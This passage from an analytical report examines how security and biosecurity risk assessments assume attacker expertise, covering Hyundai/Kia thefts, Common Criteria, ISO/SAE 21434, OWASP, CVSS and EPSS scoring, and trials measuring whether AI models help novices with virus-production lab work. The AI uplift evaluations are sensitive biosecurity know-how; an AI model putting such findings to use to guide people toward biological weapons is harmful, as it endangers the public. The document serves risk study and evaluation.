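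The missing part was an immobiliser, an electronic device that stops an engine from starting unless it recognises the right key. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which analyses American insurers' claims, found that immobilisers were standard on 96 per cent of other makers' 2015 models but on only 26 per cent of Hyundai's and Kia's. Canada had required them on new cars since 2007, and the two companies fitted them there, so they are unlikely to have overlooked the device in their American cars. US federal rules did not require it. The companies' main public defence was that their cars met federal standards, which does not show how many people they thought could steal one. Cities that later sued them alleged that they had left the device out to save money.

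The first clear warning came from Milwaukee, where car thefts more than doubled in 2021 and about two-thirds of the stolen cars were Kias or Hyundais. Across the country that year, among models from 2015 to 2019, Hyundais and Kias already had 2.18 theft claims per 1,000 insured vehicle years, compared with 1.21 for all other makes. In the summer of 2022, videos showing how to steal the cars spread on TikTok and YouTube, and the problem became national.

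The institute found that theft claims for all Hyundais and Kias rose from 1.6 per 1,000 insured vehicles in the first half of 2020 to 11.2 in the first half of 2023, while the rate for other makes stayed roughly level. This is much better evidence than anything available for Firesheep, because insurers count stolen cars, and a general rise in car crime would have affected other makes too. The cars on the road had not become any less secure in those three years, so the thieves must have changed. Many of them were teenagers who drove the cars for fun and filmed themselves, so the videos may have supplied a motive as well as the method. In NIST's terms, both capability and intent rose, and the claims data cannot separate their effects.

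Hyundai fitted immobilisers to all new cars from November 2021, and Kia added them during the 2022 model year, but these changes did not protect the millions of cars already sold. In February 2023 the companies began offering a free software update, about two years after thefts started rising in Milwaukee and roughly seven months after the videos spread nationally. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator, said the update would cover 8.3 million cars, and linked the thefts to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths.

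By then some insurers had stopped writing new policies for the affected models in certain cities, and cities, states and owners were trying to make the manufacturers pay for the thefts. Seattle sued in January 2023, and St. Louis, Baltimore and New York followed within six months. In April a group of state attorneys general asked the safety regulator to order a recall. The regulator declined in June, saying it had found neither a safety defect nor a breach of the federal standard, which did not require an immobiliser. In May the companies agreed to settle a class action by private owners for about $200 million, or around $22 for each of the some nine million cars covered.

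The makers' incentives resembled those of the web companies. Owners, insurers and cities paid for the thefts, while the makers saved the price of a part on every car. As with Firesheep, the packaged method raised the losses until the people bearing them pushed back, though the companies could have removed the weakness years earlier.

Repairs were harder for the carmakers. Facebook could switch on encryption for its remaining users from its own servers, but most Kia and Hyundai owners had to take their cars to a dealer. In 2024 the insurers' institute found that theft claims were less than half as frequent for cars that had received the update, but fewer than a third of eligible cars had received it by the end of 2023. In December 2025 the companies agreed, in a further settlement with 35 state attorneys general, to offer owners a free reinforced part for the ignition. The states put the potential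 cost at more than $500 million.

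## Security standards that score an attacker's expertise

The web companies and carmakers published no figure for how skilled they thought a hijacker or a thief had to be. Laboratories that certify smart cards have to give one, and so do many engineers who assess vehicle software, because their standards convert an attacker's expertise into points. Colleagues can dispute points they think are wrong. But the scales include no date, and a later reader can't tell from a score of "expert" when it stops being true.

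### Attack potential in certified products and cars

The Common Criteria are an international standard for testing the security of products such as smart cards. Every test is based on an assumed attacker strength, called the attack potential. Under the methodology in Common Criteria (2022), whoever specifies the product's security chooses one of four levels: Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate or High. The choice draws on a risk assessment that the standard doesn't cover. A laboratory's evaluator then tries to break in as an attacker of that level would.

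For each weakness, the evaluator works out the minimum attack potential needed to exploit it. If the assumed attacker has that much, the product fails. If not, the weakness is called "residual". It stays in the product, and the evaluator reports it along with the time, expertise and other resources an attacker would need. A certified product can therefore have a known weakness that the evaluator judged too hard for the assumed attacker to exploit.

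The evaluator adds up points for five factors: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, window of opportunity (the access an attacker needs) and equipment. For expertise, a layman scores 0, a proficient person 3, an expert 6 and multiple experts 8. The score of 8 is for attacks whose steps need experts in different fields.

ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles, offers a similar calculation. According to a manual from the software company No Magic, engineers pick a level for each of the same five factors, and the program adds up values based on ISO/IEC 18045, the ISO edition of the Common Criteria methodology. The total gives a feasibility rating on a four-step scale. The rating is not a probability, because attackers "choose the path with the least effort", according to *Attack Feasibility*, a glossary entry from the software vendor itemis.

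Here is how an engineer might score an invented attack on a car's computer.

| Factor | Maximum points | Invented attack | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 19 | Up to one month | 4 |
| Expertise | 8 | Expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 11 | Restricted documents | 3 |
| Window of opportunity | 10 | Easy | 1 |
| Equipment | 9 | Standard | 0 |
| Total | 57 | | 14 |

The two standards sort the total into differently named bands. The Common Criteria bands describe how strong the attacker must be, while the vehicle bands describe how feasible the attack is, so a higher total means a higher Common Criteria band but a lower vehicle band.

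| Total | Attack potential needed (Common Criteria) | Feasibility (ISO/SAE 21434) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | High |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | High |
| 14–19 | Moderate | Medium |
| 20–24 | High | Low |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | Very low |

With 14 points, the attack has medium feasibility. If a second engineer thinks a proficient person could do it, the expertise score drops from 6 to 3, the total drops to 11 and feasibility becomes high. The same three points could decide whether a product gets a Common Criteria certificate. A product tested against an Enhanced-Basic attacker fails if it has a flaw that needs 11 points, whereas a flaw that needs 14 counts as residual.

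Expertise has the lowest maximum score of the five factors, and elapsed time has by far the highest. A tool that makes up for missing skill will often save time too. If the invented attack took a proficient person less than a week, its time score would also fall from 4 to 1, bringing the total to 8, which is within reach of a Basic attacker. An assessor who reconsidered only the expertise score would miss the drop in the time score.

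It is less clear how to score someone who has no skill but has a capable AI system. Ansys' *Risk Graph*, a software manual, reproduces definitions from HEAVENS, a vehicle-security project that used similar parameters. HEAVENS defines a layman as "unknowledgeable compared to experts or proficient persons". Someone who gets an AI system to do the work still fits that description, so their expertise score would be 0. The AI system would presumably count as equipment, and a cheap subscription adds little or nothing to the equipment score. The smart-card version of the method counts anything under €10,000 as standard equipment.

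### Finding an attack and repeating it

In the smart-card version, evaluators score an attack twice, once for identifying it and once for exploiting it, according to *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026), slides from an industry body that works on secure chips. Expertise can add up to 7 points in the first phase and up to 6 in the second, whereas the general methodology combines the phases.

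The split suits cases like Firesheep, where a programmer built the tool and untrained people used it. Suppose an attack on a card scores 33 points and needs multiple experts in both phases. The card counts as resistant to attackers with High potential, because the threshold is 31. If the experts release a tool that a layman can use, the second phase loses its 6 expertise points. The total falls to 27 and the card's rating drops to Moderate, even though the attack was just as hard to find.

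In *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, tells evaluators to rate the whole attack path when an attack has several steps, because adding up separate ratings for each step would count the same expertise and tools repeatedly.

O'Donoghue, who chairs GlobalPlatform's group of attack experts, complains that evaluators use the smart-card method on products it was never meant for. The method concentrates on physical attacks, and a smart card often holds a key shared with many other cards, so one successful attack can be catastrophic. Connected devices usually have their own keys, and the greater danger for them is an attack that can be repeated remotely on many devices.

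Carmakers have more freedom than smart-card laboratories in how they rate the feasibility of an attack. ISO/SAE 21434 recommends three rating methods but does not specify exactly how to arrive at the rating (Roettgermann, Blossey and Schuelting, 2025). One of the methods uses part of CVSS, a scoring system for software flaws that has no entry for expertise. Whether a carmaker writes down a skill assumption can therefore depend on which method its engineers choose.

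### OWASP's average of eight factors

The risk rating methodology from OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes free guidance on software security, is simpler, and any company can apply it to its own software. A tester scores eight factors from 0 to 9 and takes the average. Four factors cover the attackers' skill, motive, opportunity and number. The other four cover how easy the flaw is to discover, how easy it is to exploit, how well known it is and how likely the defenders are to notice an attack. An average below 3 means low likelihood, 3 to just under 6 means medium, and 6 or more means high.

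Attackers with no technical skills score 1, those with some technical skills 3, advanced computer users 5, people with network and programming skills 6, and people with "security penetration skills" 9. These points measure the skill of the expected attackers, so a higher score means an attack is more likely, whereas in the Common Criteria more expertise points mean an attack is harder.

If a tester scores the attackers' skill at 3 and all eight scores add up to 22, the average is 2.75, which is a low likelihood. Raising the skill score to 6 brings the sum to 25 and the average to 3.125, which is medium. For a flaw with high impact, this raises the overall severity from medium to high. If the original sum is 30, the same change moves the average from 3.75 to 4.125, and the likelihood stays medium.

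Changing the skill score rarely changes the OWASP rating, because even the largest change, from 1 to 9, moves the average of the eight scores by only one point, and each rating band is about three points wide. In OWASP's worked example, the scores add up to 35 and average 4.375, so the rating would be medium with any skill score on the scale.

*Your Risk Framework Is Broken*, a blog post by the security company Secure Ideas, argues that with AI, the gap between a skill score of 3 and one of 9 "has collapsed" for most code analysis and custom exploit development. A tester who agreed and changed every skill score of 3 to a 9 would add 0.75 to each affected flaw's average likelihood score. The likelihood band would change only for flaws whose scores had totaled 18–23 or 42–47.

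The method's users have not always agreed on what the skill score means. In 2018, editors of OWASP's wiki kept reversing one another's changes to the score. One editor, kxp43, argued on the discussion page that attacks requiring no skill are the most likely and should score 9. James Wartell replied that the score describes the expected attackers, and that a separate factor covers how easy the attack is. His employer expected skilled hackers working for governments to target some of its systems but not its entertainment software, so the same flaw would be riskier in those systems than in the entertainment software.

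OWASP kept Wartell's reading. On its current page, OWASP acknowledges years of debate over the skill weighting, points readers to "more mature" methods and warns that it will not accept edits to the skill factor.

On that reading, a tool that helps beginners belongs mainly under ease of discovery and ease of exploit, where "automated tools available" scores 9. Raising both from 3 ("difficult") to 9 adds 1.5 to the average, twice as much as the change that Secure Ideas recommends. If a tester instead lowered the skill score because many attackers were now beginners, the attack would be rated less likely even though more people could carry it out. OWASP's instruction to score the worst-case attacker should prevent this if testers follow it.

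### Whether CVSS scores assume a skilled attacker

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives software flaws a severity score from 0 to 10. FIRST, an association of security incident response teams, maintains it. In 2026 critics often claimed that these scores had become unreliable because they rest on the assumption that attackers need skill. A director at the security company Black Duck makes this argument at length in a TechRadar opinion article. The director describes CVSS as measuring both impact and likelihood, and contends that the likelihood part "assumed that attackers needed skill and time to act".

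FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) does not vary its base score with the attacker's expertise. The base score is usually the only part that software makers and public databases provide. Scorers must assume that the attacker has "advanced knowledge of the target system" and perfect knowledge of the flaw. An attack that works reliably gets a low complexity rating "independent of the attacker's knowledge or capabilities". FIRST's *User Guide* for version 3.1 already described the instruction to assume advanced knowledge, so it is not a response to recent AI systems.

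The confusion probably comes from the name of one entry, attack complexity, which sounds like a measure of difficulty. A high rating means that the attacker must get around a built-in protection or obtain a secret specific to the target. The time and the number of attempts don't count. Secure Ideas proposes changing many high ratings to low because AI removes most of the preparation. Under FIRST's definition that would be a mistake, because the protection is still there even if an AI system helps someone defeat it.

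The critics have a stronger case against exploit maturity, an optional entry that users of CVSS fill in themselves. FIRST explains that easy-to-use exploit code increases the number of potential attackers "by including those who are unskilled". The score goes down if a user records that there are no reported attacks and no known exploit code or simplifying tools. That reduction depends partly on attackers finding it hard to write their own code, which is less safe to assume if an AI system can write it from a published description. FIRST advises users to update this entry as often as possible and to automate the process. A user who leaves it blank gets the worst-case value, so the assumption affects only scores that users have chosen to lower.

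### Severity and the likelihood of exploitation

Attackers may never target a severe flaw, and FIRST describes CVSS as one input to a wider risk assessment. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) directly estimates the likelihood of exploitation. *EPSS Model*, by Empirical Security, which runs the system, defines the score as the probability that someone will observe exploitation activity within the next 30 days. According to a diary entry from the training organisation SANS, the model uses about 1,400 signals, updated daily, including exploit databases and threat reports.

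EPSS does not rate attacker skill. If more people become able to exploit a certain kind of flaw and do so, their attacks can show up in the data and raise the scores without anyone revising an assumption about skill. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports that the model had evidence of around 12,000 exploited vulnerabilities a month.

Each EPSS score also expires, because its forecast covers only 30 days. Empirical Security's *EPSS Models*, the documentation for its paid service, lists a field for the exact time the company computed the score. Someone who finds an old EPSS score in a file can therefore tell that it has expired, which is rarely possible with an old expertise score.

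Empirical Security released version 5 of EPSS in June 2026, covering more than 318,000 published vulnerabilities. The company's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that the new version scored 0.633 and the previous one 0.514, on a measure where a random guess would get about 0.025 and a perfect model 1. The company sells support for the model, so it has an interest in these figures. It also points out that fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more can mean dealing with over half of all published vulnerabilities, few of which anyone will exploit.

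EPSS cannot replace a skill assumption everywhere. It covers only published software flaws, so an engineer cannot use it to rate a new attack on a car still in development. It also learns only from attacks that somebody noticed. If attackers used AI systems to write exploits privately, the model would lose one of its signals, published exploit code, and its scores might rise only after the attacks had begun.

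### Re-rating and the response to AI

The Common Criteria methodology allows for changes in attackers' abilities. It states that public information "may substantially enhance the attack potential of a given attacker", and it requires evaluators to search current sources during the test. An evaluator working in 2026 should therefore take account of the AI tools available in 2026. The methodology is less definite about what happens to the score afterwards, leaving each national certification scheme to decide what evidence evaluators must supply for a later re-evaluation. Legal duties to update an assessment are separate.

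*PSP Framework* (2023) explains that engineers using ISO/SAE 21434 can repeat its risk analysis at any point in development. This lets them correct an outdated expertise score but does not show them when a score has become outdated. OWASP's page has no rule on when to rescore a flaw.

The organisations behind these standards revise their guidance. ENISA issued a second version of its hardware guidance in February 2025. In October 2025 the Common Criteria Maintenance Board's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) collected 263 pages of corrections. The board calls it a "living document". The organisations could change a points table through either kind of update, but a new table would not by itself correct the scores in old reports.

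GlobalPlatform has begun to consider AI explicitly. In May 2026, O'Donoghue's slides listed "Agentic AI (new topic)" as a factor in how long an attacker needs to find a flaw and build an exploit, but not as a factor in expertise. AI could change the total most through time, given how the Common Criteria weight the two factors. The same slides divide expertise into general skill at analysing software and previous experience with the particular type of product. An AI system might supply one more easily than the other, and a single score for "expert" would not show the difference.

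Other responses address related problems. Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* describes many earlier assumptions about AI's ability to find and exploit flaws as outdated, but it offers companies advice on running a security programme, not a scoring standard. OWASP's newer AIVSS, which Spektion's *AI Security* describes as an adaptation of CVSS to AI agents, scores flaws in the agents themselves, so it does not help rate an attacker who uses one. Roche (2026), in *Are CVSS Scores Becoming an Obsolete Metric?*, reports that security leaders began to question CVSS after Anthropic released Mythos. They objected because AI systems now find so many flaws, which is a problem for severity scores whatever those scores assume about attackers' skill.

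## Biological weapons: tacit knowledge and the trials with novices

People who assess the risk of biological weapons have no agreed scale for an attacker's expertise, unlike security engineers, who can look up how many points it is worth. They have argued for decades about whether expertise is even the main obstacle. By the mid-1980s, US intelligence officials were describing such weapons as easy to make for anyone with the materials, the equipment and the published science. A few scholars replied that published science is not enough without tacit knowledge, the know-how that people learn from practice and colleagues and that written instructions do not fully convey.

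This old dispute matters more now that AI systems can explain published methods to anyone who asks. Such explanations add little if a shortage of information never held people back, but they may add a great deal if an AI system can put most of the missing know-how into words.

### Evidence from state programmes and Aum Shinrikyo

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation at George Mason University, based her case on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists, technicians and managers. She described some of them in *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea. The Soviet Union staffed Vector, a facility it founded in the 1970s, with leading virologists, but they needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with specialists from another Soviet facility to train them. Veterans of the American programme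 told her they had worked for about two decades before they felt they knew enough. Experience with one organism carried over poorly to the next, so a programme that switched organisms had to start again.

Her interviews also suggest a reason to distrust quick expert opinions. She asked a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make a biological weapon, and he said it would be easy. When she asked him to go through the work stage by stage, he thought of something else they would have to know at every stage, and finally admitted it was not so simple. Former American scientists changed their minds in the same way.

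Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, extended the argument to South Africa's programme and to Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995. She found the same obstacles there as in larger programmes, and argued that secrecy makes them worse because it stops knowledge from spreading. In a discussion of her 2014 book (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*), she wrote that Aum "operated more like a state than most terrorist groups". The cult had money and a stable base but never produced a working biological weapon.

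Kathleen Vogel, then at Cornell University, argued in a 2013 talk that analysts of such threats concentrate on codified knowledge, the kind found in scientific papers, and forget the tacit knowledge needed to use it, according to Patel's write-up. In *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, an article in a CIA journal, Vogel warned of "blind spots" that could lead to intelligence failures. In a 2016 piece for PRI, a US public radio organisation, she called for social scientists who could explain "the difficulties involved in replicating scientific experiments". At an August 2015 meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention's member states, the US delegation presented a paper on tacit knowledge that cited both scholars.

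There is good historical evidence that money and talented scientists were often not enough for a programme to succeed. The evidence is much weaker on how far a lack of hands-on skill was to blame, because there were only a handful of programmes and each had several problems. Soviet scientists worked under political interference, secrecy and central planning. Politicians left South Africa's scientists alone, but the programme's director used its resources for his own gain. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley herself attributes success and failure to many interacting factors, including tacit knowledge.

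Her argument also depends on what counts as failure. She defines a working weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered, a standard that only the United States and the Soviet Union met. This excludes the 1984 attack in Oregon in which the Rajneeshees, a religious group, made about 750 people ill by contaminating food. A group could fall well short of her standard and still do serious harm.

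Ben Ouagrham-Gormley did not present the tacit-knowledge barrier as permanent. In her reply to Eden and colleagues, she wrote that "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another". Lynn Eden, who introduced the discussion, asked whether the argument would survive new gene-editing methods, and added, "And, how would we know?" Eden was in effect asking under what conditions the assumption would lapse, and neither of them listed any. By 2024 Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had extended the claim to AI. George Mason University (2024) summarised her view that AI does not overcome the barrier because new tools require new expertise. The summary does not tie this view to a particular AI system, so a reader cannot tell which future system would count against it.

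### Replies from working biologists

In 2016 a small team at the University of Alberta made horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from synthetic DNA. The World Health Organization's advisory committee on smallpox research heard about the work that November. The committee wrote in its report that the work had not required "exceptional biochemical knowledge or skills", or much money or time. The project cost about $100,000 and took about half a year.

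People have often quoted that remark as evidence that the skill barrier is low. But the team was led by a professor who had spent his career studying this family of viruses, and "exceptional" presumably meant exceptional for a virologist. The researchers later wrote that the work needs advanced scientific training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people can use. Both descriptions can be true, because the committee compared the team with other specialists and the researchers compared themselves with the public. Neither comparison shows how long a determined beginner would need.

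In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) of SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, point out that people use "tacit knowledge" for anything from steady hands to a senior scientist's intuition. They arrange laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to follow a long procedure in order and on time, or to recognise common failures, takes weeks to months. Learning to adapt a procedure to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years.

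They argue that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and others are right about expert judgement but wrong to treat all laboratory skill as equally hard to get. They note that US institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that some 7,500 students a year enter a competition to engineer living systems. Most of those people had teachers, though, which someone working in secret would not. Their claim that the simplest routes to harm need only the basic skills is harder to assess. Historians can't easily test it against the state programmes, because those programmes were trying to build military weapons.

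Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they treat tacit knowledge as a barrier to attackers, because the things that make a technical project succeed can be described in words. One of their examples was a Norwegian far-right terrorist who did complex chemistry alone to build a bomb. They also talked to three AI models from 2024, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and judged that all three gave accurate guidance on producing a virus. They concluded that models could already guide motivated users to biological weapons.

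In the conversations, the models produced text that experts considered correct. No untrained person then tried to follow it in a laboratory, so the conversations did not test the step that is supposed to require tacit knowledge. The bomb is also an awkward comparison, because Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument depends on living organisms being less predictable than chemicals. Brent and McKelvey did establish that assessors can no longer assume the written part of the expertise is hard to find.

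### The National Academies' list of bottlenecks

The most systematic attempt to write the assumptions down, *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology*, predates chatbots. A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine published the study in 2018 for the Department of Defense. The committee rated how much concern a range of possible misuses deserved relative to one another, such as re-creating a known virus or making a bacterium more dangerous.

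It considered how usable the technology was, how well the result would work as a weapon, what expertise, resources and size of organisation the work would require, and how far a government could prevent or limit the harm. Other things being equal, a misuse that needed less expertise was therefore more concerning.

The committee also listed in a table the bottlenecks that limited each misuse in 2018, alongside the developments that could ease them. This is close to a dated assumption, since a later reader can check whether a listed development has happened. The committee advised the government to keep watching for these developments. But Academies committees disband when they finish their reports, and this one left nobody with a duty to revise the ratings when a listed development occurred. No maintained public version of the table seems to exist, although government agencies may have kept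 their own.

The Academies returned to the subject in March 2025 with *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. The new committee focused mainly on what AI tools trained on biological data added, rather than on chatbots, so its report does not update the 2018 table line by line. It concluded that the tools could design fairly simple biological molecules but not a new virus from scratch, and that the data needed to train a tool to design a virus did not exist. Someone would also still have to make any design in a laboratory. The committee recommended an "if-then" approach, in which agencies decide in advance which new data or abilities would change the risk and reassess it if one of them appears.

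The committee's conclusion about viruses needed re-examining within six months. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI to design working viruses that infect bacteria. They had started from a known virus, so the result does not plainly contradict the committee. They were also experts with a well-equipped laboratory, so the result does not change what is known about novices.

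### Early studies of help from AI

Researchers began testing that question directly in 2023, mostly by asking people to write plans or answer questions. Most of the figures below come from a comparison of these studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). The control groups could use the internet but not the AI system.

| Study | Participants | AI system | Type of task | Result |
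|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 small teams | Unnamed models | Planning | No significant difference (p = 0.64) |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | GPT-4 | Written questions | Small gains, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Claude 3 | Questions on several kinds of weapon | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Claude | Laboratory work | No evidence of a gain |
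| Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025 | 10 staff without laboratory experience | A reasoning model | Laboratory work | AI group did somewhat better, too few people to be sure |

RAND (2024) concluded from its exercise that the models did not substantially increase the risk in attack planning, since what they offered was available on the internet anyway. It also said it would want to test more models with more researchers. In OpenAI's study, accuracy on a ten-point scale rose by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. OpenAI had given the experts a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the ordinary one, so the experts' larger gain may be due to the model rather than their expertise.

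A result of "no significant difference" from a study this small is weak reassurance. It means the researchers could not distinguish the effect from chance, and with 15 teams or ten people they could have missed quite a large one. But companies and officials had little other evidence for about two years, and the models in the table were out of date for most of that time.

Results on written work began to change in 2025, when Anthropic reported that people writing plans with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as a control group, and that people using the smaller Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high.

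### Written tests that AI systems win

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, was meant to test something closer to tacit knowledge. Virologists wrote 322 questions about practical laboratory problems, many with images, and tried to choose ones whose answers are hard to look up. Other virologists answered questions in their own specialities with internet access and averaged 22.1 per cent. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent and did better than 94 per cent of the experts.

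So some of what virologists regard as know-how can evidently be written down, and an AI system can learn it. Jia and colleagues call this "weak" tacit knowledge: judgement that people could make explicit but usually haven't. The test can't measure physical tacit knowledge, such as manual skill gained through practice. It also measures only the model's knowledge, not how much of it a beginner could extract.

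In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave eight sets of written or computer-based biology problems to people without expertise, some with only the internet and some with AI models from around mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* gives the number of novices as 57. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). For four of the sets, the researchers also had scores from experts who had used only the internet, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three.

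The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were evidently failing to ask for, or to accept, some of the best answers available. The ratio of 4.16 is also hard to interpret without the starting point, because it could mean a rise from 5 to 21 per cent or from 20 to 83. Even so, the effect is large and its range of uncertainty fairly narrow, and it would be hard to maintain now that AI gives novices nothing they could not find on the internet.

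### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the only large trial to have put novices in a real laboratory. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the trial and recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. About four-fifths were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

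Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. They had a fully equipped laboratory, a stock list and a set of goals, but no instructions and no teacher. The five tasks used harmless materials and together represented the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had submitted them. The researchers registered in advance that their main measure of success would be completing the three central tasks.

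Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance, and the AI group's true success rate could have been anywhere from about a quarter to 2.6 times the other group's.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In growing cells, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and they finished about six days sooner. The p-value was 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, and it came from a one-sided test, which makes a positive result easier to reach. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7 per cent compared with 62.5 per cent) and was significant by the same test. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

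After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. For those models and users, a modest benefit is most likely, no benefit is still possible, and a very large one is improbable.

The trial was too small given how few participants succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a rough calculation, if AI had improved cell growing by the observed amount and changed nothing else, the completion rate for all three tasks would have risen from 6.6 per cent to about 8.2 per cent, or about one extra person in a group of 77.

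The internet group's results give some support to both sides of the older argument. Growing cells was thought to take a mentor, a trained eye and careful hands, but more than half of the unaided novices taught themselves to do it. This fits Jia and colleagues' view that people pick up basic skills quickly. Yet about 93 per cent of the same group could not complete three tasks in a row, even in a laboratory that someone else had built and stocked. A real attacker would also have to find the materials and equipment, but could take longer than eight weeks.

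### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

A novice with an AI system can fail because the advice was wrong, because they asked for it badly, or because they could not carry it out. Only the last is the barrier that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel described, and the completion rates do not show which of the three caused a failure.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND. They focused on one of the three central tasks, which began with choices that participants could make at a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right materials and only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested a lack of hands-on skill. But many of the 56 had asked for wrong materials as well as right ones. According to the notebooks, 27 people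 in the AI group used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used a wrong method.

That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the bench. Twelve of them did, or 41 per cent, compared with 21 per cent of the original 56. The true figure for bench skill may be lower, since people who made the right choices were probably abler in other ways too, and Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the others might have failed anyway. Still, the models' mistakes clearly account for some of the failures that a reader of the headline result would attribute to poor bench skill. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

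Experts write the questions in written tests, so the questions are precise and include the relevant facts, whereas novices leave things out and may not notice when an answer is wrong. This explains part of the gap between written tests and laboratory trials. In the Active Site trial, use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture. Those who used AI more did not do measurably better. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that watching a technique teaches something that a description leaves out.

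The two kinds of study also measure success differently. A written test gives partial credit, but someone who does 60 per cent of a laboratory procedure correctly usually ends up with nothing. Help that improves many small steps will therefore raise written scores at once but may not raise completion rates at all.

Luca Righetti, who helped to lead the trial, explained in a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that developers could once help rule out danger by showing that models did worse than experts in written biology tests. A model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to be much use to a novice. Once models pass, developers lose that reassurance, but the result does not show what a novice can do with them.

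Whether people with some training gain more from AI than novices is still unsettled. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that they may, because they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign in the cell-growing task that earlier experience in biology changed the effect of AI, but all their participants had little experience. In a 2026 study by Anthropic, 33 biologists with doctorates wrote plans. Those using Claude Mythos Preview scored an average of 0.64 out of 1, and those with only the internet scored 0.37, a significant difference. The assessors considered none of the plans fully workable. No published trial seems to have tested experts with AI in a laboratory, although they are the people most likely to be able to act on good advice.

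### Results older than the models on sale

Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, six months after their last session. Righetti counted four new leading models released during the trial. The researchers gave participants GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so participants spent most of the trial using models that developers had replaced by the end.

The delay is hard to avoid. Four people worked on the trial full-time for more than a year, designing and piloting the tasks, getting ethical approval and recruiting. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Money was a smaller problem, as the trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million Righetti gives for LAB-Bench, a well-known written test. Experts at a meeting reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also thought that testing lags behind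 what the models can do, and that tacit knowledge makes biology especially hard to measure.

Righetti suggested running laboratory trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests of each new model. He acknowledged that this works only if a developer can tighten its safeguards after a bad result. A developer can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

An old result can still be useful if it is dated, and Hong and colleagues document theirs unusually well. They name the models, say when each became available, describe the users and warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate. The result also led people to revise their views. Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to complete the central tasks. They had overestimated both what novices can do without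 AI and how much AI would help.

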